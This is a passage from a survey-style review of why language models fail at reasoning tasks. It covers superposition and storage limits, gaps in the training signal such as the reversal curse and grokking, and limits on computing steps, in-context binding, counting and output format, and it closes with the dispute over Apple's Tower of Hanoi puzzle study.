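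The match with the toy model is close, but it does not show that interference caused the loss. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output head, while a model does its multi-step computations in the layers before it. The wider models also had more layers, and the researchers had to assume that the loss from limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. Prediction loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which requires little reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in reasoning, but they did not test this.

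In the toy model, networks with more superposition had lower loss than others of the same width, because dropping a feature altogether usually raises the loss more than reading it with some noise. If interference does limit reasoning, the underlying problem is too little width rather than the overlap itself, and a network of the same width without overlaps might do even worse.

### Computing with overlapping features

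Recovering stored features is easier than reasoning, which requires a network to compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of computation with a network that had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons, each of which applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one absolute value normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network shared neurons among them and handled more features than it had neurons. Where sharing made an output falsely positive, another neuron could push it below zero, and the final ReLU would then set it to zero.

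Whether a network learns to share neurons among features depends on the training objective. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. As Shi and colleagues recount, a network trained on the usual squared error computed half of the features and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network appeared to compute all 100, although its outputs were about a fifth too small. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Someone who saw only the squared-error result might have concluded that 50 neurons were too few, but changing the objective was enough to bring in the other 50 features.

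Some limits hold regardless of training. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that compute ANDs, where the AND of two features is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any ordered list of F different ANDs, given the right weights. The same F ANDs can appear in F! orders, and each order requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(F!) bits, which is roughly F log₂ F. If the network has a fixed number of m × m tables of weights and a few bits per weight, m² must be at least on the order of F log F.

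A network of width m can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, although it can represent exponentially many. For a width of 4,096, m²/log₂ m is about 1.4 million, but the proof does not determine the constant factor. Adler and Shavit show that a limit of the same order holds even if the network makes some errors, and they design a network that nearly reaches it, using about √F log F neurons for F features. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to a design that must handle every list in the family, so one particular list may need far fewer neurons.

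The proof is based on the number of bits in the weights, as in the earlier example of storing birth cities, and does not refer to overlapping directions. So it supports the view that models run out of storage at least as much as the view that interference corrupts their computations.

### Why errors need correcting between layers

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how a network can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons. The inputs are yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. The next layer computes whether features A and B are both active by averaging the neurons connected to both.

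Some of these neurons will fire wrongly, for example when A is active together with a third feature, C. Each neuron has a different random set of inputs and few features are active, so only a small share of the neurons fire wrongly on any one input, and the average stays close to zero. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and the simplest design would use a neuron for each. In the design of Hänni and colleagues, the number of neurons grows only as the square root of the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the input features already overlap. But those factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that in the version without overlapping inputs, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle, but it is little help in estimating how wide a real network must be.

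The averages are close to 0 or 1 but rarely exact. The next layer combines many of these values and adds interference of its own, so the errors can grow exponentially with depth. An error of 0.01 that doubled at every layer would reach 0.64 after six layers, so a value that should be 0 would be closer to 1.

Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correction layer after each computing layer. Because every feature should be 0 or 1, the correction layer can push a reading of 0.1 towards 0 and a reading of 0.9 towards 1. With these corrections, a network whose width grows roughly as n^(2/3) can carry out a long computation on n features, provided that few of them are active at any step. The construction works for all but a negligible fraction of such inputs. The correction layers double the network's depth, so a computation of L steps takes 2L layers.

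This is the clearest way interference could lower a reasoning score. A network with a fixed number of layers must either use some of them to correct errors, which leaves fewer for inference, or let the errors build up. Rounding may also be harder for quantities such as distances or prices, which have no obvious correct values to round to. Hänni and colleagues studied only yes-or-no features.

Correcting errors does not require a separate layer after every step. Adler and Shavit's network recovers exact values as part of each computation, so errors never accumulate. But both networks were designed by hand, and only experiments on real language models can show whether training produces anything similar.

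### Decoding without loss

The main objection to the interference view is that overlapping directions need not lose information. In compressed sensing, if at most k of n numbers are nonzero, a decoder can recover all of them exactly from roughly k log(n/k) suitable combinations. For 100 active features out of 100,000, that is about 700 combinations, times a constant that depends on the method. The 70 false readings in the earlier example with a width of 4,096 may therefore come from a crude readout rather than missing information.

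A better decoder looks for a small set of features that together explain the activations. It might pick the strongest feature, subtract its contribution and read the rest again, so that each correct choice removes some of the noise. A simple linear readout measures every feature once with fixed weights. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and colleagues that the width must grow almost as fast as k² for such a readout to work for every combination of k features. In Vompa's more favourable result, the width grows only in proportion to k, but the readout may fail for some combinations.

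Lossless decoding has limits too. It cannot separate two inputs that produce identical activations, such as the empty and full pentagons, and it takes computation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, can do this kind of decoding in repeated rounds. But if each round takes at least one layer, the network avoids interference only by using layers it could have used to work on the problem.

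### Overlaps that help

Training also affects which features overlap. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that were often active together tended to get nearly perpendicular directions, and features that overlapped were rarely active together. The formula for random directions would overstate the noise in such a network.

Interference can improve a reading when features are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a toy network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of text. "December" and "Christmas" often appeared together, and the network gave them similar directions, so when both were present, "December" strengthened the reading of "Christmas". This constructive interference was more common in narrow layers and in networks whose training kept the weights small.

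Overlap helps only when features occur in their usual combinations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a network has to recover "Christmas" without the usual support from "December". Reasoning tests often use unfamiliar combinations so that a model cannot rely on memorised answers. Interference could therefore lower scores on these tests even if the same overlaps improve the prediction of ordinary text. But models also have the least training on unfamiliar combinations, which could equally explain a low score.

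## The view that training never taught the procedure

A network can have enough capacity for a rule, and clearly represent everything the rule refers to, yet never learn it. Training reduces error on particular examples, which may be possible without the rule. On this view, a weak reasoning score comes from the training signal. If so, a larger network trained on the same text would make the same mistakes, but better examples would improve a network of the same size.

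An informal note, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, gives an extreme version of this view, in which a language model can do every task that closely resembles one in its training data, and no others. The note also allows for rare tasks that a model can split into common ones, so almost any success, even a new proof, could count as similar after the fact. Researchers can test the theory only if they decide in advance what the training data contains, and several groups have run experiments that way.

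### Rules, shortcuts and gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower the penalty, without comparing finished solutions. A list of memorised answers, a shortcut and a general rule may all predict the training examples perfectly, in which case they have the same penalty. The network ends up with whichever one the steps reach first, and once the penalty is close to zero, little pushes it towards another.

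If every jar in the training text had held exactly one animal of each kind, adding the leg counts would always have given the right answer. So would multiplying each leg count by the number of animals of that kind before adding. A network that learned only to add would have made no mistakes in training, but it would answer 14 instead of 20 for the jar that holds one spider and two ants. A network ten times larger could also fit the same training text by only adding, so the extra size would not give it any more training signal to multiply.

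*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) documents a case of this kind in a widely used collection of true and fake news. No publisher in the collection has both true and false articles, so a program can score well by recognising a publisher's style. A pretrained transformer, which could in principle have judged the content, instead used its extra capacity to learn the style more precisely than a simple linear model did. When style stopped predicting the label, the transformer's average precision, a measure of how well it ranked the articles, fell 2.5 times as much as the linear model's.

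Networks can also rely on shortcuts when they reason latently, without written steps. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch on multi-step mathematical problems without written steps. When the training problems all followed a fixed pattern, the network learned to work through the steps internally and also solved problems unlike those in training. When the patterns varied, it overfitted to one of them and failed to generalise beyond it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports that slight changes to the training distribution can produce networks that clearly fail to combine familiar words by rule.

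The mix of training examples can matter more than their number. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), networks were trained on basic facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. They learned to draw new conclusions reliably only after training far beyond overfitting. How fast they improved depended on the ratio of conclusions to basic facts, and hardly at all on the total amount of data. If storage had been what limited the networks, the total should have mattered more.

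### The reversal curse

A gap in training can look like a gap in reasoning. For example, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, could then name the person described 96.7% of the time. But when a question reversed the order of the training sentence, accuracy was 0.1% or less. When the reversed question asked for a name, models gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. A GPT-3 model with 350 million weights failed in the same way.

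Limited capacity is a poor explanation. Each set contained only 30 facts, and the models stored many of them in one direction, so storing the other direction should have taken about the same amount of additional capacity. It would be a strange coincidence if two models that differ 500-fold in size both ran out of capacity at that point. The models also had the necessary logic, since they could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt.

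Later work has traced the failure to what networks are trained to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reversal improved greatly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of reversal also needs the right inverse relation, because swapping two names can produce a false statement.

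In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in words hidden from sentences. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, reversed 86.4% of the facts it had seen in one direction only. Gemma-3 4B, more than ten times larger and trained with a related method, reversed 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in each sentence, so that no model had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero.

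In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary next-token training but added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no new facts, yet adding them raised a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%. Ma and colleagues also prove that when a simplified one-layer transformer is trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts about other couples, gradient descent approaches a solution in which the link from Bob back to Alice is no stronger than the link from Bob to any other wife. With the added sentences and the same number of weights, it approaches a solution in which the link to Alice is the strongest.

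Training on another suggested sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", is close to practising the reversed question. The added sentences may contain no new information, but they give the model practice at producing the name.

### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

If gradient descent settles on whichever solution it reaches first, then whether a network memorises or learns the rule should depend on which is faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured both speeds on modular division, in which numbers wrap around at a prime p. For example, 3 divided by 5 modulo 7 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half of the p(p − 1) possible divisions and tested them on the rest, where memorising the first half would not help.

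Song and Ye first trained such networks on random data to measure their storage capacity, which came to about 0.785 bits per parameter. They then defined the capacity fraction, the share of a network's capacity that the training answers would take up if the network memorised them all:

f = K / (C × P)

C is 0.785 bits per parameter, P is the number of weights, and K is the number of bits needed to memorise the answers. For n training examples, K is n log₂(p + 2), because the vocabulary consists of p numbers and two symbols. When p = 113, there are 6,328 training examples at about 6.85 bits each, so K is about 43,300 bits. By this estimate, memorising the answers would use all the capacity of a network with 55,000 weights.

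The memorisation timescale is the number of epochs, or passes through the data, that a network needs to get 99% of a random dataset with the same K right. The generalisation timescale is the number it needs to get 99% of the unseen divisions right. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f and grew exponentially with it. Generalisation time fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of weights. For p = 113, their fitted formulas give approximately these values:

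| Weights | Capacity fraction f | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 0.11 | 16 | 45 |

Small networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the whole training set still got unseen divisions right as soon as they got the training ones right, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorise the examples. Success on unseen divisions lagged behind success on the training set only in larger networks, where memorising was faster. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

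The networks did need a minimum size, since the smallest ones failed on both halves within the training time allowed. But for several primes, including 113, the first networks to succeed had slightly fewer weights than memorising would have required, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers.

Song and Ye compared the network size at which the two timescales crossed with the onset of delay, the smallest size at which all ten training runs showed a delay. Across ten primes, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, and the crossing predicted the onset better than storage capacity alone did. The absolute sizes matched less closely, with the onset typically at about 32% fewer weights than the crossing. Near the onset, the shortest delay was often only a few epochs.

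The ten primes all lie between 97 and 139, and the gap between crossing and onset changes with the training settings. The measured generalisation time also includes any memorising that happens at the same time. Song and Ye tested their formulas on larger primes, where there is more to memorise. The formulas predicted that no network of any size would consistently show a delay beyond about p = 168. Some networks still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

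The larger networks learned division in fewer epochs than the small ones, but memorised sooner still. In other settings, a network that memorises first may never learn the rule. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained networks to generate images of 36 black or white pixels. The pixels were divided into groups, and each group had to contain an even number of pixels of one colour. With 4,096 training images, the networks learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Whatever the rule, they began to reproduce their training images after about 35 × N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of images, or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 images.

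For groups of six, the borderline case, networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorised them instead of learning the rule. Networks of the same size trained on 4,096 or more did learn it. This is strong evidence for the training view, because if the networks had been short of storage, extra examples would have made the problem worse. Larger networks learned and memorised faster, but even the largest failed to learn the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps.

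The networks that learned division recovered after memorising, probably in part because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, while the image experiments used none. They cite work by Varma and colleagues in which the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one, so weight decay gradually favours it. If weight decay explains the recovery, the same network could pass or fail a test of the rule depending on a single training setting.

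### A language model with an elementary-school education

Ordinary language models train on so much text that nobody can say exactly what it taught them. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on material up to fifth grade, when American pupils are about eleven. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of elementary-school material, removing advanced vocabulary, topics and notation. When they tested the filter on 6,000 passages written for older pupils, it let through about 2.5%, of which only three clearly contained concepts from beyond fifth grade.

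Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion weights on this filtered text. For each, they trained a control with the same design, amount of training text and training recipe, but on unfiltered text. They tested all the models on MathCAMPS, a set of mathematics problems sorted by school grade, and tried three ways of raising LittleLearner's scores.

| Change | Up to fifth grade | Beyond fifth grade |
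|---|---|---|
| More weights, from 0.6 to 5 billion | Large gain | Some gain in grades 6 and 7, almost none in grade 8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Clear gain | Modest gain, much smaller than the control's |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | From 34.0% to 36.8% | From 6.0% to 5.9% |

Letting the model try each problem up to 1,024 times did not close the gap either, and attempts after the first hundred added almost nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that all these methods are elicitation, meaning they bring out an ability the model already has.

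At 5 billion weights, the control did far better than LittleLearner on eighth-grade problems. A network of that size can therefore hold whatever the control used to solve them, so LittleLearner's shortfall must come from its training text.

The control also did poorly on these problems. When both models had 2 billion weights, the control solved 4.6% of the problems beyond fifth grade and LittleLearner solved 1.1%. Changing the tokenizer to split numbers into single digits raised the scores to 10.3% and 1.8%. That change more than doubled the control's score, which might otherwise have seemed to reflect the model's size or training.

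The choice of training problems also makes the reinforcement learning result less surprising. The researchers periodically limited the problems to those that the current model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This excluded problems it never solved, even when the pool included higher grades. Rewarding correct answers alone did not teach LittleLearner the missing mathematics, but nobody tested whether it could learn from a seventh- or eighth-grade textbook.

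### The smallest network that reasons as well as a larger one

More weights helped LittleLearner only with what its text covered. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Generalization?*, asked how many weights a network needs to learn all it can from a given set of facts. They trained networks on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two entities, such as "DC is the capital of the USA". The test facts were missing from the training data but followed from other facts. If A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The networks chose among ten options without writing out any steps. Random codes replaced all names so that wording could not give the answer away.

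On FB15K-237, a real graph with 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities, the loss on unseen facts fell and then rose as the networks grew, while the loss on training facts kept falling. The first version of the paper concluded that excess capacity can impair reasoning because larger networks memorise too much. A later, more cautious version still reports the U-shaped curve, but describes the best size as the smallest that suffices and emphasises that small networks can reach the same minimum loss as large ones.

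Larger networks sometimes did worse, but the evidence that size generally reduces accuracy is weak. The drop was slight, and the networks had seen each fact about 30 times. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training text also repeats facts many times, but this is much less true of obscure facts than of famous ones.

To predict the smallest sufficient size, they measured how hard a graph is to search:

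H = E × (log λ + R)

E is the number of entities, and λ is the factor by which the number of possible paths grows with each extra step. R measures how unpredictable the type of link is at each step of a random walk. Across the artificial graphs, each additional bit of H required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The straight line fitted the results fairly well (R² = 0.85) and gave a value close to the best model size for FB15K-237.

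This figure is 250 times smaller than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for stored facts, but H measures how hard it is to find a path through a graph, not how much information the weights hold. The random codes prevented the networks from using similarities between entities, so Wang and colleagues expect reasoning about natural language to need fewer weights.

In their other experiments, the training data determined the best achievable score, and a network needed a certain size to reach it. For any one graph, that score was about the same however long they trained and however many weights they added. It rose, up to a point, when the training data included a larger share of facts that followed from others.

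### How the storage side can reply

A defender of the storage view can accept all these results and still deny that they apply to ordinary language models, because a network that learns only division, or only the facts in one small graph, has nothing else to store. Even the 5-billion-weight control for LittleLearner was trained on fewer than 20 tokens per weight, while Apertus, the open model with 8 billion weights, was trained on nearly 1,900. Spare capacity in the control is therefore only weak evidence of spare capacity in Apertus.

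Competition for capacity could also slow learning, so a rule that a nearly empty network learns quickly might take much longer in one whose weights already store millions of facts. Song and Ye never mixed division with unrelated material, but theorists have begun to study networks that must learn both rules and facts, as in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026).

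Better training may itself use up storage. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models whose training had overcome the reversal curse, looking for signs that a fact and its reverse shared one internal representation. The two representations were far apart, and a simple linear test found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seemed to store each direction separately, although the tests could have missed a more complicated connection. If so, teaching a model to answer in both directions takes extra space for every fact. That would matter little for 30 invented celebrities but could matter for a model that is already near capacity.

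The best evidence for the storage side comes from LittleLearner. At 0.6 billion weights, the filtered model beat its control on elementary problems, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. Li and colleagues attribute the small model's advantage to having no algebra or calculus competing for its limited capacity. But it was also trained on far more elementary material than the control, whose text covered every level, and larger models may need less practice, as other work suggests they do with facts. One could separate the two explanations by training a small model on all of LittleLearner's text plus the advanced material, which would give it the same elementary practice but more to store.

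## The view that computing steps, working memory or the test set the score

A model may have enough capacity for a procedure, and may have learned it, yet still answer wrongly because it runs out of computing steps or loses track of the items in its prompt. It may also fail because the test requires something extra, such as an unusual answer format. If any of these explains a low score, the model should score higher with the same weights when it can write out more steps, has fewer items to track, or takes a test without the extra requirement.

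### How many steps fit into one pass

Each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. A network with 40 layers therefore has 40 rounds of computation to produce each token, however many weights each layer has. Even answering a two-hop question directly requires some of these rounds to happen in the right order.

The number of rounds can be smaller than the number of steps a person would take. Suppose a ball is under one of seven cups and someone swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times. A person would follow the swaps one by one, but a network could merge each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds of merging would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A million swaps would take 20 rounds, so the number of rounds still grows with the problem while the number of layers stays fixed.

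Complexity theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute no more than a circuit of fixed depth. Under a standard assumption about such circuits, no such transformer can track five or more objects through sequences of swaps of every length. Adding weights to each layer does not remove this limit.

Chain of thought relaxes this limit because the model runs all its layers again after each token it writes, with that token added to its input. A 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can run up to 4,000 more layer computations in sequence, using the same weights. The model can also write down where the ball is after each swap and read that back later. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with enough written steps, a transformer can do any computation that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time. Their proof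 shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they rarely give the length at which a particular model will fail. Dai and Fan (2026) measured counting in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* because, they point out, no theoretical result predicts or forbids it at any given length in the models people use.

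### Keeping items apart in the prompt

A model that reads "Alice: cook, Bob: drive, Carol: paint" has to track which task belongs to which person. Researchers call each pairing a binding. The pairs are in the prompt, so the weights don't need to store them, but the network must keep them distinct in its activations.

In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many bindings 30 open models with up to 12 billion weights could handle. Each prompt listed K person-task pairs, followed by distracting text and a question about one randomly chosen person's task. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right task a higher probability than any other task in the pool. Guessing from the whole pool would succeed 4% of the time.

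Ravulapalli and Chadha raised the number of pairs, K, until a model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between its accuracy with a single pair and chance. For a model that scores 96% with one pair, the midpoint is 50%. One model could not reliably recall even a single pair. The others fell to the midpoint at 3 to 24 pairs, and 24 was the most the test could measure.

Model size alone did not determine the result. In the Pythia family, the midpoint was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion weights. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it was 3, 10, 24 and 16 pairs at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The median midpoint was 3 pairs for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with newer ones.

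In a finer measurement on 12 models with up to 3 billion weights, however, the midpoint rose roughly as N^0.82, where N is the number of weights, so doubling a model's size allowed about 1.8 times as many pairs. After accounting for size, Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no effect of the training recipe, but only three of the models in that comparison had newer recipes.

They also trained a transformer with about 5 million weights on the task itself, and it could learn to keep three or four pairs apart. Pythia-70M, the pretrained model that failed with a single pair, had 14 times as many weights. The two tests used different criteria, but a pretrained model's limit seems able to lie well below what a network of its size could learn. So even a failure of working memory may come from the training signal.

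The task measures only recall of pairs that stay the same. Tracking the ball under the cups is harder because each swap replaces an old binding with a new one. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not test such updates.

### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan asked models to count the items in a string such as "a, a, a, a", a task that requires almost no knowledge. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text that models could take in grew about 80-fold.

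If models failed because they had too few computing steps, chain of thought should have helped. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. Sixteen of the reasoning models had reached their output token limit, so Dai and Fan quadrupled it. Those models then gained a median of about a dozen items, and the median difference across all pairs rose from zero to one.

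Dai and Fan attribute this to the identical items. A model can write "37 so far", but nothing in the string shows which "a" was the thirty-seventh, so the model cannot use the note to find where to continue. Three of the models could handle long chains of pointers and other tasks in which each intermediate result has a name, at loads up to several times their counting capacities. Chain of thought therefore seems to help when a model can match its notes to places in the prompt. Some models also had large gains or losses that the median does not show.

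Limited storage is an unlikely cause of counting errors, since adding one for each item is a very short rule. The way the items are presented also matters. One model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). In a test of 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation and the choice of symbols for 6%.

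Dai and Fan also examined the activations of six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. A linear formula could recover the running count from the activations at every depth they tested. Past a model's counting capacity, the value read from early layers still rose with the true number of items, though less steeply, while the value read from the last layer fell. The network therefore kept some information about the count that never reached its answer, but no layer gave an exact count beyond that point.

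In an earlier version of the study from May 2026, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan called the measure Stable Counting Capacity. They tested just over 100 model variants and concluded that models count with a finite set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers. The later version is more cautious and treats the link between counting and long, complex work as a hypothesis.

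### Demands added by the test

A test can lower a score by requiring a second skill. Suppose two models can each solve 80% of a set of problems. If one puts its answer in the required form 95% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and formatting errors are independent of wrong answers, they will score 76% and 40%. The gap reflects only the second skill. Hu and Frank found that harder question formats lower smaller models' scores more than larger models' scores, which fits this pattern.

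In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) measured how much performance models lose when they must answer in JSON, a commonly required format that puts each part of an answer into a labelled field. Fan gave four models 100 hard competition problems from the MATH collection. The models reasoned freely, followed detailed instructions in prose, or filled in a JSON form that asked for the same details.

| Model | JSON | Detailed prose | Free reasoning |
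|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | – | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% | 53.7% | 62.3% |

Requiring JSON output changed no model's score by more than 4 points on grade-school problems. On the hard problems, it lowered Haiku's score by 36 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 28, and the longer instructions account for only 8 or 9 points of each drop. Both models regained at least four-fifths of the lost points when they reasoned freely first and then filled in the JSON form.

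The two models failed for different reasons. Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit on output length, which often cut off its answers. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when the limit was four times as high and none of its answers were cut off. In a separate test, Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, a structured message meant for another program. This format led the model to write almost no reasoning, which lowered its score to 10%, from 60% when it reasoned freely.

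Fan concludes that models with spare capacity can follow a required format without losing accuracy. "Capacity" here means how far a model's ability exceeds what the task demands, not the number of bits stored in its weights. Fan estimates ability from accuracy with free reasoning. Spare capacity in this sense does not explain the results well, because Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same accuracy with free reasoning but differed by 36 points with JSON. Strong models can lose accuracy too. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a loss of seven correct answers out of 133.

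### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most widely discussed case began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted to make problems harder without requiring new knowledge, so they used four puzzles that come in many sizes. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, the fewest possible.

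In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer count as wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size, usually with 25 attempts at each size. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, most models failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. Models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed,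 even though they had plenty of tokens left.

A shortage of storage in the weights cannot easily explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because the same short procedure solves five disks and ten. The models might have memorised solutions to small puzzles without learning the procedure, which would be a training problem. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by putting an algorithm in the prompt, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The test is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi than for the checkers puzzle, where the algorithm was a trial-and-error search and the model still had to find the right moves.

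In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took the results as evidence that language models generalise poorly beyond their training data. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that people fail because they lack memory, whereas models have gigabytes of it. This comparison confuses two kinds of memory. The gigabytes hold the model's weights, but keeping track of the disks depends on activations and on what the model has written so far.

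### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen first objected that a full list of moves can exceed a model's output limit. The table below shows how the list grows at about ten tokens per move. The last column shows the chance of finishing without a mistake if a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

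| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost zero |

The models had up to 64,000 tokens, which is enough to list every move for eight disks but not for 13. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the models reached this limit and suggested that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

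The second objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included these impossible puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore produce the procedure, but they may have memorized it rather than worked it out, since the web is full of programs for this puzzle. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, but its point about impossible puzzles was correct.

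In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, long before the output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports them on this point, since no answer was cut short in its Tower of Hanoi tests with a limit of 30,000 tokens.

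In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To make output length less of a constraint, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still had trouble with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

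When the boat held four people, the model reliably solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. Those puzzles are much shorter but allow few valid routes. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and accuracy may collapse on different puzzles for different reasons. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so models may have been trained on few of them.

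### Small errors over many steps

The last column of the table shows that accuracy can collapse even if a model is just as likely to get each move right. A sudden drop in the score therefore does not prove that a model has reached a fixed limit.

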